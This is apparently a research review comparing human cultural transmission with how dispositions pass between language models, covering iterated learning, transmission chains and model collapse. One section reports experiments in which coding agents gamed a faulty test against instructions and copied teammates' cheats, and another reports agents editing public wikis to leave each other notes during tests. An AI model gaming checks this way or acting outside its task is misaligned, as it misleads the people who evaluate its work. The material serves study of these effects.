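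The students did state their preference. They usually began instructing a newcomer as soon as one arrived, and most of what they said was accurate. About 10% of the rules they gave newcomers were myths when the wait was two or three minutes, such as a claim that it lasted five, compared with 4% when the wait was one minute. They rarely just ordered a newcomer to choose a colour. Some groups also demonstrated the worse colour by choosing it once.

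A newcomer could therefore learn to prefer red from what the others said, from what they chose or from the coins. The experiment can't separate these influences. It also gave members an unusually good reason to explain themselves, because nobody could earn anything until the newcomer agreed. Baum and colleagues suggest that people who could choose their own anagrams might make less effort to explain.

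In two pilot sessions from the same project, observed informally, groups fell into a rigid pattern of choosing blue. The experimenter eventually made them solve some red anagrams, but they usually failed to notice that no wait followed and went straight back to blue. So a tradition could persist even when the members had evidence against it.

The other observation is that, in the pilot sessions, groups of shy people hardly spoke until someone outgoing joined and got them talking. The researchers then changed the instructions to encourage talking, but casual conversation still seemed to depend on whether a talkative person joined, and that person's influence lasted after they left. Sociability is much more like a disposition than a preference for red cards is, and a newcomer can pick it up from the group's mood without any instruction. However, the researchers didn't measure sociability.

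Schotter and Sopher (2003) compared stated and displayed habits directly, in an experiment that Mesoudi and Whiten describe. Two players each chose one of two options without communicating, and earned money only if they chose the same one. One option paid the first player more, and the other paid the second more. Some pairs saw a record of what all the earlier pairs had chosen and earned. Others received advice from the previous pair about what to choose and why. Advice produced conventions that lasted for long periods, with occasional sudden changes. Players who saw only the record kept switching. Photographs had been enough for the tower builders, who only had to imitate what they saw, but these players also had to guess what a partner would do.

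### Mistrust after the slave trade

Each generation in the anagram experiment lasted 12 minutes, but Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, looked for mistrust that had lasted more than a century. Early in the slave trade, armies and raiders captured most victims, but people later began to kidnap, trick and sell those close to them. In the 1840s, a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had been enslaved. Kidnappers had taken just over 40%, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%.

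Boyd and Richerson had argued that people rely on rules of thumb when good information is hard to get, and that the rules that work best become more common. Nunn and Wantchekon reasoned that mistrust would have been useful in places where a neighbour might sell you into slavery. They used historical records to estimate how many people the transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades had taken from each ethnic group. They compared these estimates with a 2005 survey in which more than 20,000 people in 17 African countries rated their trust in relatives, neighbours, the local council, and their own and other ethnic groups.

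People trusted all five less if their ethnic group had lost more members to the slave trade, relative to the size of its land. Trust was about 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in the measure of slave exports. The effect is modest, and by Nunn and Wantchekon's figures the slave trade explains about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

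The causation could also run the other way, if groups that were already mistrustful had supplied more slaves. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore re-estimated the effect using each group's distance from the coast, where traders bought slaves. In most of the regions they studied, Africans had not traded overseas before the slave trade, so distance should have had little other influence on trust. The new estimates were about the same size or larger. They also found that people who lived further from the coast were more trusting in Africa, but not in ten Asian countries or in a sample from Chile and northern Europe.

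Instead of inheriting their mistrust, people may still have good reason to mistrust those around them because the slave trade badly damaged courts and governments. Nunn and Wantchekon could test this because 45% of respondents no longer lived where their ancestors had, and people who move take their attitudes with them to new surroundings. If weak institutions explained the mistrust, it should depend mainly on how many people slave traders had taken from the place where a person lives now. That did matter, but the number taken from the person's own ethnic group mattered about two to four times as much.

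They could not rule out every other explanation. If trust is partly genetic and slavers caught more of the trusting people, the remaining population would have been less trusting even without cultural learning. It is also unclear whether the mistrust is stable or slowly fading. After Germany was reunified, researchers estimated that 45 years of division had created differences in political attitudes that would take another 20 to 40 years to disappear. The slave trade lasted for more than 400 years, so its effects could still be wearing off.

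The survey also had no question about how people became mistrustful. Parents probably passed mistrust on both by stating it, when they warned their children about the neighbours, and by displaying it, when their children noticed whom they avoided.

### Does any human evidence match hidden transmission?

None of these studies found anything like the language model that passed on its preference for owls through lists of numbers. The tower builders came closest, since they learned without conversation, but they copied designs they could see in the photographs. A true match would require people who preferred three-legged towers to write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers, and people who read those lists to start building three-legged towers. None of these researchers tried this, and it would be very surprising if it worked.

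People learn things without noticing. A child can pick up a local accent although nobody describes it and the child never decides to copy it. But the accent is still displayed, since it is audible in almost every sentence and a stranger could identify it from a recording.

The study of mistrust can't provide an example either, because nobody recorded what generations of parents said and did in front of their children. The lack of a record doesn't show that the children saw and heard nothing that could have taught them mistrust.

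## Which parts of model training resemble social learning?

Most of Boyd and Richerson's terms have a counterpart in model training, but somebody other than the learner usually chooses what the learner copies. A newcomer to one of the anagram groups could ignore the others' advice, whereas training adjusts a student model's weights to fit whatever examples its developers supply.

| Term | Among people | In model training |
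|---|---|---|
| Learner | A newcomer who picks up habits from others | The student model |
| Demonstrator | Anyone the newcomer watches or listens to | The teacher model, or anyone else whose text is in the data |
| Variant | One way of doing something, such as a wetter bread recipe | One way of answering, such as with a goblin metaphor |
| Generation | A round of newcomers learning from those before them | A round of producing data and training a student on it |
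| Direct bias | The learner prefers a variant for its own features | A filter or reward model favours answers with certain features |
| Indirect bias | The learner copies a successful or admired person | A developer picks the most capable teacher |
| Conformist bias | The learner favours the most common variant | A developer collects several answers to a question and keeps the most common |
| Guided variation | A person alters a habit through experience and passes on the new version | Reinforcement learning alters a model, which then writes data for another |
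| Natural selection | Some habits help people survive or gain influence | Popular models produce more text, and developers retire others |

A reward model is a model that scores answers, usually because developers have trained it to predict which ones people would prefer.

Indirect bias has the closest parallel in model training. A developer who wants a student model to be good at mathematics will probably choose the teacher model with the best mathematics scores. The student may then also pick up phrases the teacher uses often, much as people pick up irrelevant habits from those they admire.

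Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model that tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat the high-scoring ones is learning from its own experience, as in guided variation. But the reward can only favour answers the model already gives occasionally, and biased transmission also depends on existing variety. It is clearer to call reinforcement learning guided variation, and to keep "biased transmission" for cases where a filter sorts one model's answers before another model trains on them.

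Training by itself is closer to copying a random person than to conformity. Suppose a teacher names the owl in 60% of its one-word answers and the cat in 40%. A student that trains on enough of these answers should name the owl about 60% of the time. But developers can use a setting called temperature to change how a model picks its words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4, and the owl's share rises to 69%. If the next student trains on answers from a teacher at this setting, the majority answer becomes more common, as it would among conformists.

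### Who chooses what to copy?

In Nakata and colleagues' example, a reader chooses a Nobel laureate's textbook over one by an unknown author. A student model makes no such choice and cannot ignore the text it is trained on. Developers choose the teacher model and write the prompts, filters discard some of the teacher's answers, and reward models may rank the rest. Many of these filters and reward models are language models, but the student is rarely one of them.

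*The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) summarises one account of why people copy selectively, in which genes and culture may have evolved together and left people with a tendency to copy prestigious individuals and common habits. A student model has no such evolutionary history. Developers filter its training data for their own purposes and can replace the filter before the next training run. If a disposition spreads among models, the data and the rewards are therefore the first things to check.

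Jansson describes how people filter and recombine new information based on what they already believe. What a student model learns from an example likewise depends on its earlier training, but the model does not decide which examples to accept.

Models and people also differ in how many others they learn from and influence. A person hears only the small part of a language that their family, friends and colleagues use. A model trains on the writing of a whole population, and then millions of people who have never met may talk to the same model. An update can change the model's replies to all of them overnight. Han (2026) therefore argues in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that linguists should not count a language model as just one more speaker.

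### How model-written text reaches later models

Deliberate training on synthetic data is the easiest route of transmission to study, because developers know which model wrote the data and can train a control student model on another model's answers.

A model writes many answers during reinforcement learning, and developers can also conveniently reuse the high-scoring ones to fine-tune its successor. Any habit that the reward happened to favour will be common in those answers, and a developer may not notice it until somebody searches the data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

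Text written by models can also enter training data through the web, which is a less controlled route. In May and June 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) made about fifteen thousand edits to a few small German wikis. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia explain in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) that OpenAI was testing the agents on timed questions. The agents found that they could edit the wikis and left notes there to help one another. A moderator eventually deleted almost everything, but the typical page stayed up for about fifteen days. Anyone who collected web text in that time could have gathered these notes as training data.

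Model phrasing can also reach the web through people. Han discusses research by Yakura and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT's release, people made more use in unscripted speech of words that ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve". The increase was greater for words that ChatGPT favoured more strongly. In a randomised experiment, people who encountered a word in conversation with an AI were more likely to use it later. Someone who has picked up "delve" this way may write it in an article without a chatbot's help, and a later model may train on that article. A filter that removes AI-written text would not catch the article, because a person wrote it.

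The evidence for this last route is incomplete. Han treats the return to training data as a possibility, and it is often impossible to tell from written text whether an author absorbed a word or pasted it from a chatbot. The trend can also reverse. Later GPT models used "delve" much less, and its use declined in several kinds of podcast. People may have begun to avoid the word because it sounded like AI, or they may have encountered it less often. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more.

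### Do models copy selectively without retraining?

A model might favour some kinds of content when it reads another model's text, even though a student model cannot choose its training data. Researchers test this without changing the weights, by putting one model's output into the next model's prompt, as in the children's game of telephone.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took material from five earlier experiments on people. They had the January 2023 version of ChatGPT summarise each text, then summarise that summary, then summarise the result again. They ran five such chains per experiment. In a story about a girl's flight to Australia, ChatGPT kept more of the bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class, by about 12 percentage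 points. It also favoured details that fitted gender stereotypes, by about 6 points, and social information such as a student's affair with a professor, by 32. The largest gap was in a report on running shoes, where it favoured warnings of danger over other statements by 52 points.

People had shown the same preferences as ChatGPT in the original experiments. An evolved tendency to notice threats may explain these preferences in people but cannot explain them in ChatGPT. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people's preferences influenced which stories they kept telling, and therefore what ChatGPT learned from. Jansson cites evidence that people also acquire some of their copying preferences through social interaction in childhood, so the model's bias need not be very different from ours.

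Most of the changes happened in the first summary, so these chains revealed little about repeated copying. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They used 20 starting texts and told the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. To look for cultural attractors of the kind Sperber described, they fitted a straight line to each property of the texts, such as how positive they were:

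final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, *I*/(1 − *s*), which is the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose texts that start at 0 end at 0.3, and texts that start at 0.5 end at 0.4. Then *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.2, so the attractor is at 0.375 and has a strength of 0.8, which means the starting text has little effect on the result.

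Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, which gave them the most freedom, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had a stronger attractor than the other properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Results from a single step could mislead. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B seemed less toxic than Llama3-8B at first, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic after nine steps.

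A more recent model did not seem to favour negative content the way ChatGPT had. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked each Gemini 3.0 Flash agent in chains of 100 steps to share the important parts of a message with the next. Emotional language became milder, especially when it expressed moral anger or similar negative feelings. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a summary can keep a bad event while describing it calmly. But the preferences found in 2023 may not be typical of language models.

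Gemini also changed how certain the texts sounded. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very cautious to absurdly confident. Their certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. In a separate test with a news article, about 9 of 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but expressions of doubt usually disappeared almost immediately.

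A model in a chain sees only one text, so it can favour certain details but cannot choose between authors. When models can see what several others have done, they often follow the majority. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) measures this tendency as a "majority force", which is weaker in larger groups. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether models conform only because others may be right or also to fit in, and found signs of both in up to five of six models.

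Models can also appear to copy the most capable member of a group without judging who that is. In the naming games of *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), agents had to agree on a name when no answer was correct, and the group adopted the stronger model's choice. The paper proposes that larger models more consistently choose the name that appears most often in their memory, and the other agents gradually adopt it. Someone who saw only the result might mistake this for prestige bias.

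The agents on the German wikis mostly copied in proportion to what they could see. De Marzo and colleagues studied pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If *ρ* is the share of one form on the page, a newcomer used that form with probability:

*μ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>)*ρ*

Here *μ*<sub>A</sub> is the chance that an agent writes the form when it sees only the rival, and *μ*<sub>B</sub> is the chance that it writes the rival when it sees only the form. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. If both chances were 5% and 60% of uses on the page were "R4", a newcomer would write "R4" 59% of the time, while a conformist would write it more than 60% of the time. The agents mostly chose pages that others had just edited, rather than looking for successful ones. Among equally visible pages, whether a few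 agents or fifty had written there before made little difference.

The agents copied less when they already had a habit. For example, they still wrote "confirmed" in capitals 14% of the time when they saw only the lowercase form. De Marzo and colleagues know which text was available but not what each agent read, so they cannot rule out selective reading. The laboratory results may also differ because those agents had to respond to a group's opinion, while an agent on a wiki could continue in the style of the page.

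### How cheating spread among agents

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether it spreads among agents that can see one another's work. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write special code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input only.

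Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record that labelled their teammates' code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33% cheated, although the record was still empty. A sentence in the team instructions explaining how code was accepted seems to have caused the increase. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

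Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied among other models. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

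In one experiment, agents shown the same cheating code copied it 96% of the time when it had been accepted, but only 68% of the time when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the decision. This looks like indirect bias, with acceptance as the sign of success. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents could learn even from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that correct code always failed. Vaid thinks that agents may have treated acceptance as permission, learned a method from the code, or both.

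Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but it reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

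*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) distinguishes between vertical transmission (from one generation to the next) and horizontal transmission (among members of the same generation). The cheating spread horizontally among Vaid's agents, but no model inherited it. The agents ran on released models whose weights never changed, so a fresh copy of GPT-5.6 Luna with an empty record would be no more likely to cheat than before.

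The effect carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. With an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The disposition in these experiments is a readiness to copy a cheat, and GPT-5.6 Luna had that readiness before it joined any team.

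A new model could inherit the agents' cheating if a developer saved their code and trained the model on it. A filter that accepted only code that passed every visible test would keep the successful cheats and discard all the correct solutions. Vaid leaves open whether a new model would learn a lasting habit of cheating from this data.

### Is this culture?

Some researchers think ideas about human culture now also apply to machines. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) adopts the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or help to pass on. Two student models with the same base model but different teacher models could differ culturally in Boyd and Richerson's sense, unless learning from others requires a mind.

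Machines may affect every part of cultural evolution. They produce new variants, such as images and strategies for games, and they pass on what people have written. They also influence which variants spread, because recommendation systems determine what many people see. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people select among AI systems, so human preferences shape how machine behaviour evolves.

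Some experimental evidence suggests that machines can start a human tradition. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) compares 15 groups of people with 15 groups that included three machines in the first generation only. Each group had five generations of eight members. The machines could change how people solved problems in later generations if they found a strategy that people rarely discovered but could easily learn and teach. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that people and AIs may already be producing the kind of data from which AI could develop a cumulative culture, though this is speculation.

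In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see the models primarily as intelligent agents. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers. People can form new beliefs and goals and test them against the world, and without such innovation there would be nothing worth imitating.

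This view fits the many decisions developers make in training. It fits Vaid's experiments less well, because no person told the agents to copy a cheat, and the instructions forbade it. But Vaid had built the shared record, and a sentence about how it worked was enough to start the cheating. Farrell and colleagues' comparison with bureaucracies helps here, because a badly designed rule can also make officials behave in ways nobody intended.

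James Evans, a co-author of the 2025 article, has since given machines a more active role. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) still deny that AI systems are best understood as humanlike minds, but they call a model both an instrument for studying culture and "a new actor" that changes it. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the 2025 article, still calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

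Both sides could accept that a student model picks up its teacher's dispositions. Farrell and colleagues might compare this to a printer who sets a new edition of a book from an old one and repeats the misprints.

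## What should happen when each learner learns only from the last?

A printer who sets each edition from the previous one will repeat most of its misprints, but may also "correct" an unusual word that was right. After enough editions, the text may owe more to what printers expect than to what the author wrote. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett saw this happen with drawings in 1932. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) recounts that he showed someone a picture of an owl, asked for a copy from memory, and gave that copy to the next person, and that after 20 rounds people were drawing a cat.

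In *iterated learning*, each learner learns from the previous learner's output, then produces the output that the next one learns from. A lineage of models does this if each model trains only on its predecessor's text. In Bartlett's chain, the drawing turned into a cat because of how people remember and redraw, as in Sperber's theory of attraction. Selection can't explain the change, because nobody in the chain had several drawings to choose from.

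### Why the chain returns to what learners expect

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Their learners use Bayes' rule, which combines new data with what the learner expected beforehand. The earlier expectations are the *prior*, and the combined result is the *posterior*. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

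*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

Here *P*(*h*) is the prior, *P*(*d* | *h*) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and *P*(*d*) is how likely the data is overall.

Suppose there are only two kinds of teacher. Owl-lovers name the owl in 80% of their answers and the cat in the rest, and cat-lovers do the reverse. A learner starts by assuming a 25% chance that its teacher is an owl-lover, then reads a single answer. If the answer is "owl", that probability rises to 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 57%. If the answer is "cat", it falls to 8%. The learner then *samples* from its posterior, so after reading "owl" it has a 57% chance of becoming an owl-lover. Finally, it writes one answer for the next learner.

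If the chain starts with an owl-lover, the next learner is an owl-lover with probability 0.8 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.08, or 47%. That probability falls to 32% and then 27% for the next two learners. If the chain starts with a cat-lover, the probability of an owl-lover rises from zero to 18%, 23% and then 24%. Both chains settle at 25%, which is exactly the prior.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under their assumptions, learners' beliefs always end up distributed according to the prior, whatever the first learner believed. The first learner's influence fades because the prior shapes the chain again at every step. Once learners' beliefs match the prior distribution, the data they write matches what a new learner expects on average, so there is no further drift. Giving each learner more data slows this process but doesn't change the final distribution.

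The proof assumes that all learners share the same prior, learn and write in the same way, and know how likely each piece of data is under each hypothesis. It also assumes that each learns from one predecessor, although Griffiths and Kalish get the same result for a large population in which every newcomer learns from a random member. No belief can be assumed to help its holders attract more pupils. Finally, the chain of learners must be able to get from any belief to any other. If owl-lovers wrote only "owl" and cat-lovers wrote only "cat", no learner would be misled, and either preference would last forever.

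A learner's prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limits on memory and knowledge of other subjects, so it need not be innate. A student model's prior would include whatever its base model learned in earlier training. If every generation starts as a fresh copy of the same base model, the assumption of a shared prior is reasonable.

Kalish and colleagues tested the prediction on people in 2007. Each student learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another, and that student's answers became the training examples for the next, for nine generations. The first student in each chain learned from examples that followed a rising line, a falling line or a curve, or from random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line, the relationship that earlier experiments had shown people learn most easily. Three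 others settled on a falling line.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the same method to estimate GPT-4's prior expectations. In one task they showed the model ten coin flips, asked how often the coin would come up heads, and used the answer to generate the next ten flips. The 100 chains started with coins that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Over 12 rounds, most moved towards estimates near 0% or 100%, as people's estimates do in similar experiments. The results show how GPT-4 interprets a prompt, but its weights never changed, and Zhu and Griffiths caution that neural networks in training are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

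### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner could instead adopt whichever hypothesis has the highest posterior probability. In the owl example, anyone who reads "owl" then always becomes an owl-lover, because 57% is more than half. In the long run, half the learners are owl-lovers, although the prior is only 25%, and the same is true for any prior between 20% and 80%. But with a prior of 19%, reading a single "owl" leaves the posterior below half, so owl-lovers disappear in the first generation.

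Griffiths and Kalish found the same kind of sudden change in a simulation with 260 possible languages. Four were *compositional*, meaning that parts of a word stood for parts of its meaning, and the other 256 matched words to meanings arbitrarily. When the prior gave the four compositional languages a combined probability of one half, learners who sampled spoke them about half the time. Learners who picked the most likely language spoke only compositional languages if they heard one or two utterances, but arbitrary languages began to appear when they heard three. When the prior gave the four compositional languages a total probability of 1%, these learners never spoke them.

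Over many generations, learners that sample a hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability only return to their prior, while learners that pick the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate it. It therefore matters which kind a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that the standard way of training neural networks can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis.

### How much data keeps a habit alive?

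The owl-lovers passed on one answer per generation, but a student model may train on thousands. To see what difference this makes, suppose that learners estimate how often to name the owl, and that any share from 0 to 100% is possible. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, describe the prior for this kind of problem with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The learner behaves as if it had already seen *a* answers that name the owl and *b* that don't, so its prior mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *x* of the *n* answers it now reads name the owl, its average estimate becomes:

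(*x* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

A teacher that names the owl with probability *θ* will do so in *nθ* answers on average. Putting *nθ* in place of *x* shows that the expected distance from the prior mean shrinks in each generation by a factor of:

*n* / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 1.8, so that learners expect the owl in 10% of answers. If the first teacher names it in 60%, the gap to close is 50 percentage points.

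| Answers per generation | Gap left after ten generations | Average share of owls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 18% |
| 100 | 82% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 59% |

With 1,000 answers per generation, half of the original gap would remain after about 347 generations. The chain still ends at the prior, but no developer is likely to train that many generations. A large dataset can therefore preserve a disposition that the learner would not otherwise have.

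These averages are the same whether learners sample from the posterior or use their best estimate. Individual chains vary around them, especially when *n* is small. With ten answers per generation, the owl will soon disappear almost completely from some chains but last longer in others.

The formula's inputs are hard to estimate for a language model. If the prior were worth 2,000 answers instead of two, a student that read 1,000 answers would lose two thirds of the gap in one generation. Examples also differ in how much they reveal. A list of numbers presumably carries much less information about owls than a sentence that names one, so 10,000 lists might be worth only a few plain answers.

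The formula also suggests that an experiment with one generation can miss a weak bias. Reali and Griffiths had people learn two competing words for the same object. A single generation showed no clear preference for using one word consistently, but the preference became obvious after a few. A student that seems to copy its teacher faithfully may therefore still begin a slow drift over later generations.

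Chazelle and Wang proved that giving each generation slightly more data than the last can stop the drift, so that the original belief survives indefinitely with a probability as close to 100% as one likes. When there is a fixed list of possible beliefs, the amount of data needs to grow only with the logarithm of the generation number, so it increases as much from the 10th generation to the 100th as from the 100th to the 1,000th. For a quantity that varies continuously, they needed the data to grow roughly in proportion to the generation number.

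### Model collapse

Machine-learning researchers have a different worry about the same kind of chain, which they call *model collapse*. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on generated data gradually lose rare material and produce less varied output. One cause is that a sample can miss rare material by chance. If a word appears once in every 1,000 sentences on average, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a new model trained from scratch on a sample without the word will have no examples of it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the true pattern exactly, and training may not find the best version the model could represent.

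For developers who collect text from a web full of chatbot output, the risk of collapse depends on whether they throw away the old data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, but that a high enough share of real data can keep models stable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research in which adding synthetic data to the existing stock had very different results from replacing the stock, although adding it is safe only under certain conditions. Findings also vary between settings. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) mentions cases where a small proportion of synthetic data did serious damage and others where synthetic data helped.

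Real data would also weaken an inherited disposition. Suppose people write 100 of the 1,000 answers in each generation and name the owl only 10% of the time, which matches the learners' prior. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 900/1,002 per generation, so 34% of it remains after ten generations, compared with 98% without human answers. The human writing that protects a lineage from collapse could therefore also make the first teacher's preference fade, unless people happened to share it.

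A lineage can avoid collapse and still become more biased. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2's text leaned further to the political right over successive rounds of training on synthetic data. They tried three ways to prevent collapse, including adding new data to the old, and the lean kept growing even when they controlled collapse. Different sets of units in the network seemed to be responsible for the collapse and the growing lean. A political lean is much closer to a disposition than a lost word is, so a developer who checks only that a model's writing stays varied could miss a change in its dispositions.

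### Do language models amplify their biases?

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied iterated learning to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They assume that each learner settles on the most likely hypothesis, and argue that a lineage of such learners will move towards the hypothesis with the highest prior probability. They also add a step between generations in which a filter or a task rules out some hypotheses. The lineage should then end at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that remain.

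In Ren and colleagues' first experiment, models had to work out which of five objects would turn on a light. Each model read a few examples, stated a rule for every object, and wrote new examples for the next copy of itself. The researchers called one object "screen" and added an unrelated sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. Over the generations, the models became more confident that the screen did not turn on the light. This happened more easily when the examples gave weaker evidence about the rule. Every copy read the same sentence, so it acted as a shared prior and did not have to be passed on through the examples.

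Checking the models' work corrected most of their mistakes but left this bias in place. Without checks, the last rules in GPT-3.5's chains explained an average of 4.8 of the 8 original examples. When a program tested each rule against those examples and the model could revise it, the average rose to 7.7. The screen rule passed these tests because it did not conflict with any of the examples, and 80% of chains ended with it, compared with 70% without checks. A filter for correct answers may likewise fail to remove a habit that doesn't make answers wrong.

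In another experiment, which had no explicit rule, models made up acronyms for lists of words, such as "IL" for "infinite loop", and each generation learned from the previous one's acronyms. The models tended to produce acronyms that were also common words. In one set of chains, 4 of the 20 starting examples (20%) were common words, and after repeated copying the share reached 94%. When Ren and colleagues passed on only the uncommon acronyms, the share ended at 25%.

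In both experiments, the models learned from examples in their prompts, so their weights didn't change. Ren and colleagues therefore also trained Llama-2-7B over several rounds on its own answers, which another model had ranked for helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer, though less so when the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise ones. But the same model went through every round, so it could retain what it had learned earlier, and the ranking itself may have rewarded length.

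*SIGMA* (2026) separates these two routes in its experiments on collapse. In one condition, every generation restarts from the same base model, so only the data can carry a change forward. In the other, each generation also keeps the previous one's weights. The first is a better test of inheritance, but *SIGMA* describes the second as closer to how models train on their own output in practice.

### Structure that rises and then falls

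Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran chains of ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, repeating each condition with five random seeds. The first generation trained on 50,000 passages, mostly written by people. Each generation then wrote 50,000 passages to train the next, which always started from a fresh copy of the base model. Guo and colleagues kept every passage, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model rated best. The larger model rated passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they contradicted themselves, and whether a summary preserved their meaning.

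They wanted to know what would happen to compositionality, which they measured by whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar grammar. For example, a sentence about Mary giving John a book and one about a teacher giving a student a prize have similar meanings, so they score well if both name the giver, the gift and the recipient in the same order. The scores for LLaMA-2-7B were:

| Passages kept | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
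|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without the quality filter, compositionality rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Guo and colleagues explain this with a theory of human language in which learners simplify what they hear. This at first makes the language more regular, but if nobody needs to be understood, learners keep simplifying until the language can no longer express much. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) saw something similar when copies of Llama 3 passed on invented words for coloured shapes. The languages became easier to learn, but some ended up with impoverished vocabularies unlike human ones.

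The fall is better established than the explanation for the rise. The first models might have become more regular simply by dropping inconsistencies in human writing. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues also started chains from artificial text that was already completely regular. In those chains, compositionality rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. The quality filter is also an imperfect stand-in for communication, because the judge scored passages but never took part in a conversation.

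Other changes also fit a drift towards what is easy for the models. Rare irregular verbs became regular first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared earlier than simple sentences. When each generation passed on 5,000 passages instead of 50,000, compositionality peaked after one or two generations instead of three, as expected if less data gives the prior more influence.

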